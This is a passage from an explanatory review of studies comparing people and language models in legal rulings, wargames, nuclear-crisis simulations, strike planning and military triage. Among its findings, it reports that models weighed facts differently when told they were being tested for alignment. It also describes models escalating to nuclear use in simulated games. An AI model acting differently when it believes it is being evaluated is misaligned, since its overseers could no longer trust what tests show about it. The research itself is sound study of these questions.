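| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

Some of the less capable models made the same mistakes as the judges. More than half of GPT-4o's wrong answers confused where the friends lived at the time of the accident with where they lived later, as the judges' did. GPT-4o and both Llama models also tended to avoid the Kansas cap, as did the judges, who were apparently reluctant to leave an injured woman with a third of her damages. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did not confuse where the friends lived or tend to avoid the cap.

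Similarly, in the kidney study, extended reasoning left the models' choice as far from most people's as before. In all three experiments, the models tended to follow a principle that people endorse in public but often set aside in practice, such as deciding by the law alone or treating patients equally. Posner and Saran think this comes partly from the training text. Judges' opinions give legal reasons, so a model trained on them has little chance to learn about influences that judges leave out. The companies' safety training may also contribute.

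If this is right, a more capable model should decide more like people where they reliably follow the accepted rule, as the doctors often seemed to, but may decide less like them where they break it out of carelessness, sympathy or a sense of justice. A developer who wants a model to make the same exceptions as a particular judge or commander would need to give it examples of those exceptions, including ones the judge or commander has never explained in writing.

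## Whether security experts and language models choose alike in the same simulated crisis

Few officials have ever managed a crisis between nuclear powers, so researchers compare people and language models in wargames, where players act as officials or commanders in an invented crisis. Players usually receive an account of events so far, a list of available forces and a set of options. After they choose, the organisers describe what happened next and ask for another decision.

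### A clash in the Taiwan Strait

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran the same wargame with 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and with three OpenAI models. In the scenario, Chinese militia boats are crowding American warships near Taiwan and have fired on a US helicopter. The players are deputy cabinet officials advising the president, whose priorities are, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalation.

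In the first move, each team recommended when the ships could fire, and whether a new AI defence system could choose targets or fire by itself. In the second, the system had misfired and killed Chinese militia members, and the team chose a response. Teams could select several of the 21 options across the two moves, which ranged from diplomacy to invasion. The researchers designed the game to have no best answer. They varied the AI system's accuracy, the crew's training, and whether China wanted to escalate after the deaths.

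GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each played 80 games with the same briefing and options, plus descriptions of the players' backgrounds. But each model had instructions to simulate a team of people as accurately as possible rather than decide for itself. A model's forecast of what people would do can differ from its own decision, as GPT-4o's forecasts of judges' votes differed from its own verdicts.

| Players | Actions chosen about as often as by experts | Choices changed with crew training | Aggressive second move after a restrained first |
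|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | – | No | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 of 21 | Yes | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 of 21 | No | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 of 21 | No | 86% |

An action counted as a match if the researchers found no statistically significant difference between how often the experts and the model chose it. This standard is loose because there were only 48 human teams. By a rough calculation, if half of the teams chose an action, a model could choose it in almost two thirds of its games and still match.

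GPT-3.5, the oldest model, matched the experts on the most actions, but it was also the only player whose choices changed with the crew's training, so its decision rule differed from the experts' in at least that respect. The count also gives every action equal weight. GPT-3.5 chose to fire on Chinese vessels in 23 more games per hundred than GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Lamparth and colleagues don't list this among its differences from the experts, so the experts may also have been readier to fire than GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

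In the first move, all three models chose "hold fire unless fired upon" more often than the experts did. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also more often let the untried AI weapon system choose targets while a person controlled the firing. In the second move, all three more often increased defence production. GPT-3.5 also favoured calling up civilian reserves or a draft, GPT-4 favoured domestic intelligence-gathering, and GPT-4o favoured clandestine or special operations.

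Before choosing, the models wrote out a discussion among the simulated players. Longer discussions led to more aggressive choices, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts but made GPT-4o more aggressive than them. Longer discussions also led all three models to select more actions, which made them less like the experts. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of aggressiveness is subjective. It counts 12 of the 14 options in the second move as aggressive, including gathering foreign intelligence, so a model may appear more aggressive because it selects more options.

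The simulated discussions were poor. Players each made a short statement and rarely disagreed, even when instructed to, which the researchers called "farcical harmony". The researchers then described every player on a team as a strict pacifist, or every player as an aggressive sociopath. Neither description significantly changed any model's choices in either move. Real pacifists would surely advise the president differently from sociopaths, so the models were hardly simulating the people described to them. Newer models may do better, since the discussions improved between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

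### Two committees and one China

George Mason University adapted the same scenario for an exercise in December 2023. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes how a committee of people and a committee simulated by GPT-4 received the same background, instructions and scripted updates. University staff played China and responded to each committee separately.

This time the human players were more aggressive than GPT-4. They threatened force, used offensive cyber operations, imposed wider sanctions and escorted merchant ships through the strait. Their diplomacy consisted mainly of setting red lines. GPT-4 recommended high-level talks, and considered legal action after China attacked an American satellite. It signalled a willingness to escalate only late in the game, when China was massing forces. China backed down in the human players' game, but in GPT-4's game it prepared to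 invade Taiwan by attacking Kinmen and Matsu, two groups of Taiwanese islands.

Jaffer and Jones suggest that GPT-4's caution encouraged the attack, and they may be right. But each committee played only once, so the exercise can't show which approach is better, or whether another group of officials would have been equally forceful. The Americans playing China were also not fully separated from the human committee's discussions, and that committee's firmness was partly a bluff, because it had decided not to defend the islands by force.

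The two committees also faced different situations after their first decisions, because China reacted to what each had done. To keep the information the same throughout, researchers have to fix the second move in advance, as Lamparth and colleagues did. Their players therefore could not influence how events developed, which made the game less like a real crisis.

GPT-4 produced ideas the people had missed, such as plans for evacuation, humanitarian aid and countering Chinese propaganda. The human players said afterwards that they would probably have considered these ideas and often adopted them. But GPT-4 also did not answer some of the questions it was given, and its priorities mostly stayed the same while the people shifted theirs towards longer-term goals. These results support using a model as an adviser more than they support replacing the committee with one, provided that officials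 can resist automation bias.

### A model in the role of Russia

In November 2025 the same university had ChatGPT play Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a crisis that begins when Russia anchors a drilling platform, escorted by naval ships, in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. The game's five turns represented about a day. No person played Russia from the same brief as ChatGPT, so the attachés and outside specialists on Russia used their knowledge of the country to judge how realistically ChatGPT played it.

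They found ChatGPT's behaviour coherent and in some ways familiar. When Norway tried to board the platform, ChatGPT sent armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN, banned exports of Arctic oil, released staged video of the boarding and began underwater operations that Russia could deny. It kept up the pressure without starting open conflict. The attachés disagreed about how to respond.

But the experts also found the model too rational. It never made a nuclear threat or did anything that seemed disproportionate or emotional. One expert remarked that it was logical and measured, qualities people don't always associate with the Kremlin. It once proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment, which seemed unconnected to any Russian aim.

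Wolfe attributes much of this to the instructions, which penalized escalation and described Russia's institutions and priorities but not Vladimir Putin's temperament or willingness to take risks. ChatGPT's restraint therefore doesn't show how it would behave with different instructions. Resemblance to people is also not always desirable. The model would have needed to act more recklessly to play Russia convincingly, but an army would not want that from a model that advised its commanders.

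### Nuclear crises without human players

The models in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) were far less restrained. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's next action, announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Models could bluff by announcing one action and choosing another.

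At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. The models sometimes reduced their level of violence, but none ever chose any of the eight options that involved some kind of concession.

GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, and it lost all of those games against the other models. When there was a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won 75 per cent of them. Testing it only in open-ended games would have made it look safe. However, Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference.

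Full nuclear war occurred three times, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. The other two wars occurred when the game replaced GPT-5.2's action with a more extreme one, as it occasionally did to represent accidents and unauthorised attacks. In one of those games, GPT-5.2 had ordered nuclear strikes on military targets in the disputed territory, which it described as strictly limited, even though an accident could escalate them.

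In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, published on the website War on the Rocks, Panda and Reddie (2026) replied that such games provide data on language models, "not on the human behavior that underpins conflict". They regard a wargame as a way to study human judgement under pressure. Organisers want to know what players decide, which intelligence they ignore, and whether their colleagues calm them down or egg them on. Players explain much of this in a discussion after the game, but a model's explanation may not describe what caused its choice.

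Panda and Reddie are not surprised that models escalate. Much of the published writing on nuclear strategy concerns threats and resolve, and much less covers how to end a nuclear war or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, while officials express their doubts in private. A model trained on public text would learn mostly from the threats. This explanation is plausible but untested. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson ran their own game between two AI-controlled nuclear powers and say the source of the escalation is still unknown.

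The two sides disagree less than the headlines about Payne's results suggest. Payne, too, says that researchers must check models against known patterns of human reasoning before using them to study strategy. A government that plans to let a model advise its leaders needs data on models. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, would use open-ended wargames only to look for failures in such models, and would not let a wargame involving models influence policy or crisis response without a safety case that outsiders could audit.

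### What human players add

Payne calls the rate of nuclear use high by historical standards, since no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But unlike real leaders, players in a game know that their choices won't kill millions of people. Payne's game also had a winner, and people who wanted to win might have used nuclear weapons often too. Researchers would need to have people play the same game to tell how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the rules. Historical research cited by Lamparth and colleagues gives some reason to expect a difference between people and models. It found that early American attempts to replace human players with computer models led to play that seemed more rational but included more nuclear use.

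No single rate describes how ready a model is to use nuclear weapons, because the rate depends heavily on the form of the question. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models for a single recommendation in each of 76 crises that might escalate. Depending on the model, between 8 and 23 per cent of recommendations were to threaten or use nuclear weapons, and no model recommended actually using them more than 1.9 per cent of the time. These figures don't contradict Payne's, because a game with many turns gives a player more chances to use nuclear weapons and an opponent who may use them first.

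The benchmark has no human group either. If researchers added one, they would find it hard to decide which of a model's answers to compare with the human choices. When Jensen and colleagues gave a model each crisis prompt five times, reordering the options each time, it gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of prompts.

Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, did compare newer models with people, though the people were students and not experts. Groups at American universities had played countries or organisations in four simulations, about the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. In each round, a group chose one economic, one security and one political action, each from a list of three to six. Six models received the same reading material and lists. This is how often they chose the same action as the students:

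| Model | First round (63 choices) | Second round (45 choices) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

Someone picking at random from three to six options would agree with the students between 17 and 33 per cent of the time. Four of the models did clearly better than that in the first round, but none did in the second.

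Solopova and colleagues suggest that models and people update their strategies differently as a crisis becomes more complicated, but the study's design offers simpler explanations. The students heard and discussed the results of the first round before they chose again. The published prompt asked each model for both rounds at once, for every country in the simulation, so the models apparently made their second choices without knowing what had happened after the first. The wildfire simulation, where models and students agreed most, also had only one round, so it raised the agreement figures for the first round but not the second.

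The study doesn't report how often two groups of students playing the same country would have agreed. Without that benchmark, we can't tell whether 54 per cent is close to the best possible result or well short of it.

### Military planning at Nellis

Military planners usually work on more practical problems, such as which aircraft should attack a target, by which route and with what support. In 2025 a unit from Nellis Air Force Base ran a trial in downtown Las Vegas in which people and AI tools drew up such plans. Henley reports for the Air Force in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best tool produced plans in under a minute, and 97 per cent of them were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met the standard.

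These figures compare the best tool with typical people, and the Air Force's account gives no average for the tools. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) adds that the company behind the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written material before giving its software the problem. If people had to do that work themselves, they and the tool did not start from the same information, and people may have spent some of the 19 minutes on it. An officer who took part described some of the tools' plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave people a good starting point.

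Breaking Defense (2026) reported that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that producing possible plans is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's planning framework. The software's lead over people was also new. In an earlier trial in the same series, it was about as accurate as people, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. It was about 400 times faster, but not all of its plans would have worked. A general told Breaking Defense (2025) that people would have to keep checking the plans for the foreseeable future.

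Other military exercises don't test whether people and AI make the same decisions. *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports plans for American troops to play against an AI-controlled enemy. The tournament will show who wins. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment at the US Army's staff college that compared a staff of 14 students with two students using AI agents. This comparison can show whether AI saves labour, but it can't isolate the AI's decisions because people made decisions on both sides.

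The Nellis trial did not test moral judgement. Richards and Arrington explain that a viable plan was essentially one that could work given limits such as fuel and available forces. By that standard, a plan to destroy the rocket launcher would be equally viable whether it killed three civilians or thirty. A commander might reject most of a tool's plans on moral grounds, and the tool would still score 97 per cent.

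The Taiwan game came closer to testing moral judgment, because deciding when to fire on militia boats is partly a moral decision. But the researchers classified the options only as aggressive or de-escalatory, and the president's stated priorities included American lives but not Chinese ones. Either kind of choice can be right or wrong, so even perfect agreement on that scale would not have shown that the models and the experts agreed about what was right.

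In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 choose military actions in 90 simulated conflicts, counted their attacks on civilian targets, and scored the harm to civilians that each model tolerated. Llama chose an average of 3.47 attacks on civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The average harm score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a test that stopped after a few turns would have underestimated it. Those models are now dated, and no people played the same simulations. If officers played them under the same rules, researchers could compare how many civilian targets the officers and the models attacked, and whether the officers also tolerated more harm to civilians as the conflict went on.

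## Whether people and models weigh the facts in the same way

Suppose an officer approves strikes based only on whether few civilians are likely to die, and a machine approves them based only on whether they are likely to succeed. Researchers test both on easy-to-hit targets in isolated places and hard-to-hit targets in crowded streets. The strikes likely to kill few civilians are then also the ones likely to succeed, so the officer and the machine agree on every case.

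When the researchers vary the two facts independently, the verdicts look like this:

| Expected civilian deaths | Chance of success | Officer | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Strike | Strike |
| Low | Low | Strike | Hold fire |
| High | High | Hold fire | Strike |
| High | Low | Hold fire | Hold fire |

They now agree on two of four cases, no more than expected by chance, so their kappa has fallen from 1 to 0 even though neither has changed its decision rule.

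### How to estimate a factor's weight

A conjoint experiment varies several facts at once, each independently of the others, so researchers can measure each fact's effect by comparing average answers. The officer approves every strike with low expected deaths and none with high expected deaths, a difference of 100 percentage points. The officer also approves half of the strikes with a high chance of success and half of those with a low chance, so the chance of success has no effect. For the machine, the chance of success has an effect of 100 percentage points and expected deaths have no effect.

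Most deciders care about more than one thing. Suppose a third decider rates the four strikes, in the order of the table, at 80, 40, 60 and 20 out of 100. The two strikes with a high chance of success average 70 and the other two average 30, so a high chance of success raises the rating by 40 points. The strikes with high expected deaths average 40 and those with low expected deaths average 60, so high expected deaths lower the rating by 20 points. Political scientists call each of these differences an average marginal component effect. If researchers had used only the easy, isolated targets and the difficult, crowded ones, they would have seen ratings of 80 and 20 and could not have told how much of the 60-point gap came from each fact.

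A weight of this kind depends on the values the researchers chose. If "high" meant a 95 per cent chance of success and "low" meant 90 per cent, the chance of success would hardly affect anyone's decision. The average can also hide a more complicated rule. A commander might refuse any strike that is likely to fail, regardless of civilian deaths, but give those deaths a lot of weight when a strike is likely to succeed.

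### What moves a model towards war

In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) ran a conjoint experiment on GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model. The model played the leader of a nuclear-armed country deciding whether to intervene abroad, in five scenarios that resembled recent or feared wars. One involved a self-governing island that the country claimed. Each scenario varied seven facts with two possible values each, giving 128 vignettes per scenario and 640 in total. For each vignette, the model rated how likely it was to invade 100 times, on a scale from 0 (definitely not) to 100 (definitely).

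The average rating was 34.9. Each fact changed it by this much:

| Fact | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| High domestic support | +25.6 |
| High probability of victory | +22.9 |
| Universal international condemnation | −8.9 |
| High military deaths | −7.6 |
| Severe economic shock | −6.5 |
| High civilian deaths | −5.7 |
| Closing window of opportunity | +1.1 |

Chupilkin finds it concerning that civilian deaths mattered least of the four costs. The choice of values may partly explain this. "Low" meant up to 5,000 civilian deaths in the first month but 1,000 or fewer military deaths, while "high" meant at least 10,000 for both. If thousands of civilian deaths in the "low" condition already affected a model's answer, the "high" condition may have changed it less.

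Civilian deaths also lowered the rating more when victory was likely (8.0 points) than when it was unlikely (3.4 points). Ratings were already low when victory was unlikely, so they had less room to fall.

Four other models then rated one of the scenarios, in which a great power considers invading a neighbour that is moving towards a rival alliance. The table of effects shows differences between the five models, all of which are now old, although Chupilkin calls the results remarkably consistent. In three of the five, the largest effect came from something other than domestic support or the probability of victory. International condemnation had the largest effect on GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, and a closing window of opportunity had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Oddly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also gave invasion a lower rating when victory was likely.

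### A lower score and a different rule

Chupilkin's 2026 experiment, described earlier, collected 12,800 judgements from 20 newer models. Adding one sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values lowered the average willingness to start a war by 13.43 points. The drop ranged from 5.4 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 26.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, whose average fell from 26.83 to 0.06.

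A lower score can come from the same decision rule, with the facts given the same relative weight. If the sentence had taken 10 points off each of the third decider's ratings, they would have become 70, 30, 50 and 10, but success would still have raised a rating by 40 points and deaths would still have lowered it by 20. If the sentence had halved every rating, both effects would have halved too, and success would still have counted for twice as much as deaths.

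To separate the two, Chupilkin rescaled each model's scores so that they had the same spread with and without the sentence. A general shrinking of the scores could then no longer pass for a change in priorities. These are the average sizes of the effects, in standard deviations:

| Forecast | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Civilian victims | 0.81 | 0.88 |
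| Domestic support | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Military victims | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Economic cost | 0.29 | 0.08 |

So the sentence changed how the models weighed the facts as well as the overall level of their answers. In nine models, the factor with the largest effect changed from success to civilian victims, mainly because success had lost influence, and no model changed in the other direction. In eight of the 20 models, the effect of civilian victims shrank relative to the other forecasts. The models also gave less weight to dead soldiers, so the sentence did not make them more sensitive to casualties in general.

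The average scores alone would show that every model had become more peaceful, but not which considerations the models were now responding to. Chupilkin does not accuse the models of deception, and the experiment couldn't show it. The practical problem is that an army would probably test a model openly before using it, and the model might weigh the facts differently when given a real brief.

The forecasts said only "low" or "high", so nobody knows how many deaths each model's answer reflected. Officers might well become more cautious too if they learned that researchers were checking their values, but the experiment had no human group, so it can't show whether their priorities would change in the same way.

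### How Americans weigh civilian deaths

Political scientists have run similar experiments on people. In the one closest to the strike case, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (*Too brutal for war*, 2026) asked 1,046 American adults in January 2023 to imagine Japan in conflict with both China and Russia. Participants compared ten pairs of possible American strikes on a Chinese or Russian factory that was making weapons for warships. Each strike had a 65 or 95 per cent chance of success and would kill "some", "many" or "a massive amount of" people. The weapon used ranged from a cyber attack to a nuclear bomb.

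The number of deaths influenced people most, although the chance of success mattered too. *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?*, Peace Research Center Prague's summary of the study, reports that people favoured strikes with fewer casualties even when these were less likely to succeed. With deaths and the chance of success held constant, people liked cyber attacks best, followed by conventional, cluster, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

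In *Attitudes toward the Use of Force*, Dill and Schubiger reached a similar result with 3,000 American adults in 2017. Participants read about an American invasion of a fictional country, Esor, then judged five pairs of attacks and five pairs of overall strategies. They wanted to keep civilian deaths low and preferred military targets to civilian ones. An attack's contribution to victory also mattered, but only keeping American soldiers alive overrode everything else.

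Dill and Schubiger also varied the reason for the war. Some participants read that terrorists in Esor were about to attack the United States, and others that there was no sign of a threat. The threat made people more supportive of the invasion, but it did not change how they weighed the features of an attack in the way the moral theory being tested predicted. It seems to have raised overall support with little change in how people weighed the facts. Chupilkin's models changed in both respects in response to a sentence that contained no information about the war.

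The evidence is too weak to conclude that people put lives before success while models put success first unless they are told that someone is testing their values, although the results look that way at first. Chupilkin's models decided whether to start a war, whereas the people in these surveys mostly compared ways of fighting one. The ranges used for deaths and success also differed. Allison and colleagues varied deaths from "some" to "a massive amount" but success only from 65 to 95 per cent, which gave deaths more chance to affect people's choices. In Dill and Schubiger's attacks, civilian deaths ranged from two or fewer to more than 2,000.

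People's priorities also depend on the trade-off researchers offer them. Allison and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Sagan and Valentino in which most Americans would back nuclear strikes "killing 2 million Iranian civilians" if this saved 20,000 American soldiers. The respondents were members of the public, who may weigh such trade-offs differently from commanders. To find out whether officers and models weigh civilian deaths alike, researchers would have to ask both about the same strikes, with the same numbers.

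The experiments would also have to include the right facts, because a conjoint experiment can't measure the weight people or models give to a fact it leaves out. *A Matter of Principle* (Dill, Myers and Schubiger, 2026) found that American support for an intervention depends on the consent of the people who live there, over and above the cost and the likelihood of success. Neither of Chupilkin's experiments varied local consent, so a model could match people on every forecast in those prompts and still ignore consent.

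People may also weigh the facts wrongly, so a model that matches them isn't necessarily correct. Many philosophers think that civilians who work in a munitions factory for an unjust war have a weaker claim to protection than those who contribute nothing. Dill and Schubiger found no consistent sign that their participants agreed. The participants may have been right, since international law doesn't draw this distinction either, but a model's agreement with them would not settle the question.

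*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), a study not about war, put the same questions to people and models about a doctor who either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it internally, to an outside authority or to the press. The models broadly reproduced the pattern in people's judgements of the doctor's character, but they saw reporting the fraud as more public-spirited and less hostile than people did. In four of the five models, competitive motives were also less closely connected with the judgement of character than in people. This is weaker evidence than a conjoint experiment would give, because the researchers measured the motives that people and models saw in the doctor and did not vary them independently. But it suggests that similar judgements of a person can rest on different views of why the person acted.

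### When no ranking fits

A conjoint experiment can produce a weight for each fact even if the individual answers contradict one another. Wasson and colleagues therefore tested whether the answers were transitive, meaning that if A is at least as bad as B, and B is at least as bad as C, then A is at least as bad as C. Without transitivity, nobody can rank the options from worst to least bad.

The model in their military example breaks this rule because it treats target A as worse than B, B as worse than C, and C as worse than A. Asked to choose between A and B, it picks B. If it is then offered C instead of B, it picks C, and if it is then offered A instead of C, it returns to A, the target it first rejected. Its final choice therefore depends on when someone stops asking.

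For the real test, the researchers used seven kinds of wrongdoing, such as physical cruelty, unfairness and disloyalty, which make 21 pairs. Each of five models judged all 21 pairs at six levels of severity, then judged them again with the order of the two acts swapped, which gave 60 sets of choices. In 36 of these sets, all 21 choices were consistent with a single ranking of the seven wrongs. Random answers would produce far fewer, because fewer than three in a thousand of the possible patterns of 21 choices fit any ranking.

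However, the rankings were unstable. Swapping the two acts changed the ranking, or the contradictions that prevented one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. At one level of severity, the swap almost exactly reversed Grok's ranking. GPT-5.2 was the most stable model. Ten of its 12 sets fitted a ranking, and the swap made no difference at three of the six levels of severity.

Wasson and colleagues also tested whether a model's choices might vary because it has several sensible rankings and draws on a different one each time. Such choices would not be incoherent, since morality allows for reasonable disagreement. But a mixture of rankings could account for only 13 of the 60 sets.

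### How averaging creates a ranking

Averaging can make such choices look orderly. Suppose a model compares the three targets in two presentation orders, and these are the probabilities that it judges the first-named target worse:

| Comparison | One order | The other order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worse than B | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| B worse than C | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| A worse than C | 40% | 90% | 65% |

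In one order, the model leans towards A over B, B over C and C over A, which is a cycle. In the other, all three leanings reverse, which is also a cycle. The averages give a consistent ranking, with A worst and C least bad, but the model didn't follow it in either order.

Averaging had a similar effect in the experiment, giving four of the five models a clear ranking that resembled people's. Of those four, only GPT-5.2 also produced its averaged ranking in individual sets, and only at one level of severity. The choice of cases may partly explain the resemblance to people. At every level, human raters had found the example of physical cruelty worse than the example of disloyalty. At the most severe level, the cruelty example is a boy setting traps to kill stray cats, and the disloyalty example is an ambassador joking abroad about the stupidity of Americans. A model that ranks the cruelty example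 first may be responding to how bad that act is, without ranking cruelty above disloyalty in general.

The researchers switched off the models' reasoning because they needed the probability of each answer before the model had written anything. They also had to exclude Claude, because its developer does not release those probabilities. With reasoning on, the models might be more consistent, or they might only give good arguments for each answer in a cycle.

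Averaging hides divisions in how people weigh the facts, just as it hides divisions in their ratings. If half of an army's officers decided only by civilian deaths and the other half only by the chance of success, a conjoint experiment would find that officers give the two equal weight. The American surveys have the same limitation because their main results are averages over a thousand or more people.

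### What shared difficulty shows

In *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, Davidson (2026) asked 1,854 American adults and six models that reason before answering to judge the same pairs of invented social media posts. For each pair, they chose which post was more likely to break a policy on hate speech. The posts' features varied independently, including the slur used, if any, the topic, the author's apparent race and the number of likes.

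The models chose the same post as the person in 68.5 to 80.8 per cent of pairs, depending on the model, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. Most of this agreement came from one obvious cue, how offensive the slurs were. Models and people agreed on 84 to 97 per cent of pairs when the slurs differed most in offensiveness, but on 49 to 60 per cent when both posts contained the same slur or neither contained one.

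Low agreement between models and people on the harder pairs does not prove that they weigh the remaining facts differently, because people may disagree with one another just as much once the obvious cue is gone. Only one person judged each pair, so agreement between people cannot be measured for comparison.

The same pairs were hard for both people and models. When the slurs were the same, people took 31 per cent longer and the models' reasoning was 51 to 306 per cent longer. The models matched people 51 to 63 per cent of the time in the fifth of pairs with the longest reasoning, compared with 75 to 95 per cent in the fifth with the shortest. Davidson suggests using reasoning length to pick out cases for human review, which seems sensible because it can be measured without knowing the correct answer.

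For single decisions, the correlation between a person's time and the length of a model's reasoning was only 0.15 to 0.19. When Davidson grouped the pairs by their combination of slurs and compared the averages, the correlation rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. To check whether averaging alone had caused the rise, Davidson sorted the pairs into random groups of the same size, and the average correlation stayed below 0.2. The pattern is therefore real, but it holds for kinds of case, and the length of a model's reasoning about one post is a poor predictor of how long a particular person would take over it.

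When people and models find the same cases hard, they are responding to the same feature of the task, here the lack of an easy way to decide, but they may still decide differently. Almost any method that checks the strongest cue first, and looks further only if that cue does not settle the matter, will take longer when the cue is missing. For example, an officer and a machine might both spend longest on a strike with a high chance of success and many expected deaths, but the officer might then hold fire while the machine recommends the strike.

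Summaries of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning give some further evidence. Davidson and two assistants read 200 of them. When the slurs were the same, 95 per cent of the summaries mentioned the topic of the posts, compared with 78 per cent when the slurs differed, and more of them mentioned likes and replies. This fits the idea that the model used secondary facts when the slurs could not settle the choice. But a summary may leave out what drove the choice, and nobody recorded which facts the people used.

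### People are inconsistent too

Order and wording sway people's moral judgements too, so it would be unfair to reject a machine for inconsistency if an officer is at least as inconsistent. Wasson and colleagues say it is still unclear whether these effects are larger in models.

In Davidson's experiment, two of the six models tended to choose whichever post came first in a pair, a bias that people did not share. Across all pairs, people chose the first post 49 per cent of the time, while Gemma 4 chose it 61 per cent of the time and Kimi-VL 66 per cent. These two models favoured the first post even when one post was plainly more offensive. Both are fairly small, and Davidson reports no such preference in the other four.

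People and models may also respond to different details. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) added details to moral dilemmas about the consequences of an act, the emotions involved or the relationships between the people. All three kinds shifted people's judgements, but details about consequences had the least effect. The paper suggests that models respond more to explicit practical justifications and less to the emotional cues that drive human intuition. Only 20 people took part, so the finding is tentative. If it holds, an officer and a model could be equally easy to sway but make mistakes on different briefs.

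Some of a model's inconsistency is easier to deal with than a person's. An officer who has just compared two targets will remember the answer, so asking the officer again with the targets swapped proves little. An operator can give a model both versions in separate runs and, if the answer changes, pass the decision to a person. Averaging the two answers would be a mistake, because the result could look like a firm preference that the model does not have. The effect of being tested is harder to remove. Chupilkin recommends comparing a model's answers in obvious tests with its answers in less obvious ones, but an army can't be sure that even its most realistic exercise looks like a real strike to the model.

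## Whether soldiers would delegate to a machine fitted to their own values

Engineers can also try to make a machine weigh the facts as a particular person does. In March 2022 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, announced In the Moment, a programme that attempts this for battlefield triage, the choice of which wounded people to treat first. The programme investigates whether soldiers would leave such choices to a machine that shares their priorities.

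### Decisions on which trusted experts disagree

Two experienced medics faced with the same casualties may treat different people first, both for good reasons. Engineers usually test a machine against correct answers, but there are none when trusted experts disagree. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) borrows a solution from medical imaging. Radiologists often draw the edge of an organ in slightly different places, so researchers accept a program's line if it falls within the range of the experts' lines. DARPA planned to measure the range of experts' priorities in triage and check whether a machine's priorities fell within it.

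DARPA's call for proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), asked for machines that could make difficult decisions with no human oversight, and ruled out methods that needed a person to make or supervise those decisions. Its examples included a machine modelled on a group of highly experienced medics, for soldiers with little medical training, and a machine tuned to the commander of a field hospital, such as a colonel who is also a trauma surgeon. The colonel would probably have to answer for the machine's decisions, so DARPA reasoned that the machine would have to decide very much as the colonel would.

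*DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to a machine. Turek, who managed the programme, looked for the basis of trust in human characteristics such as risk tolerance, whereas AI researchers more often look at error rates.

### From test questions to a triage decision

Researchers first measure a medic's attributes, meaning tendencies that affect the medic's decisions. They present short scenarios and ask the medic to choose between fixed options. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), which describes an early set of scenarios, each option has a label showing whether it reflects a high or low level of an attribute such as risk aversion. The latest results use four attributes, which McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision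 Making*, define roughly as follows:

- **Merit focus:** how far someone prioritises patients by their moral responsibility for the situation
- **Affiliation focus:** how far someone prioritises patients by their ties to the medic's own unit
- **Personal safety:** how far someone puts their own safety first when triage is dangerous
- **Search or stay:** how far someone prioritises looking for more casualties over treating those already found

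The medic's answers produce a profile with a number for each attribute. The profile leaves out anything the attributes don't cover, so a medic who always treats children first could have the same profile as one who ignores age.

Engineers then set the machine to that profile. The software company Kitware developed a way to do this in which a language model never chooses the patient, as Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, explain. The model reads the scenario and all the options, together with five similar examples that already have scores. For each attribute, it writes a short explanation and scores every option from 0 to 1. An ordinary calculation then finds the option whose scores are closest to the profile. With two attributes, the distance is:

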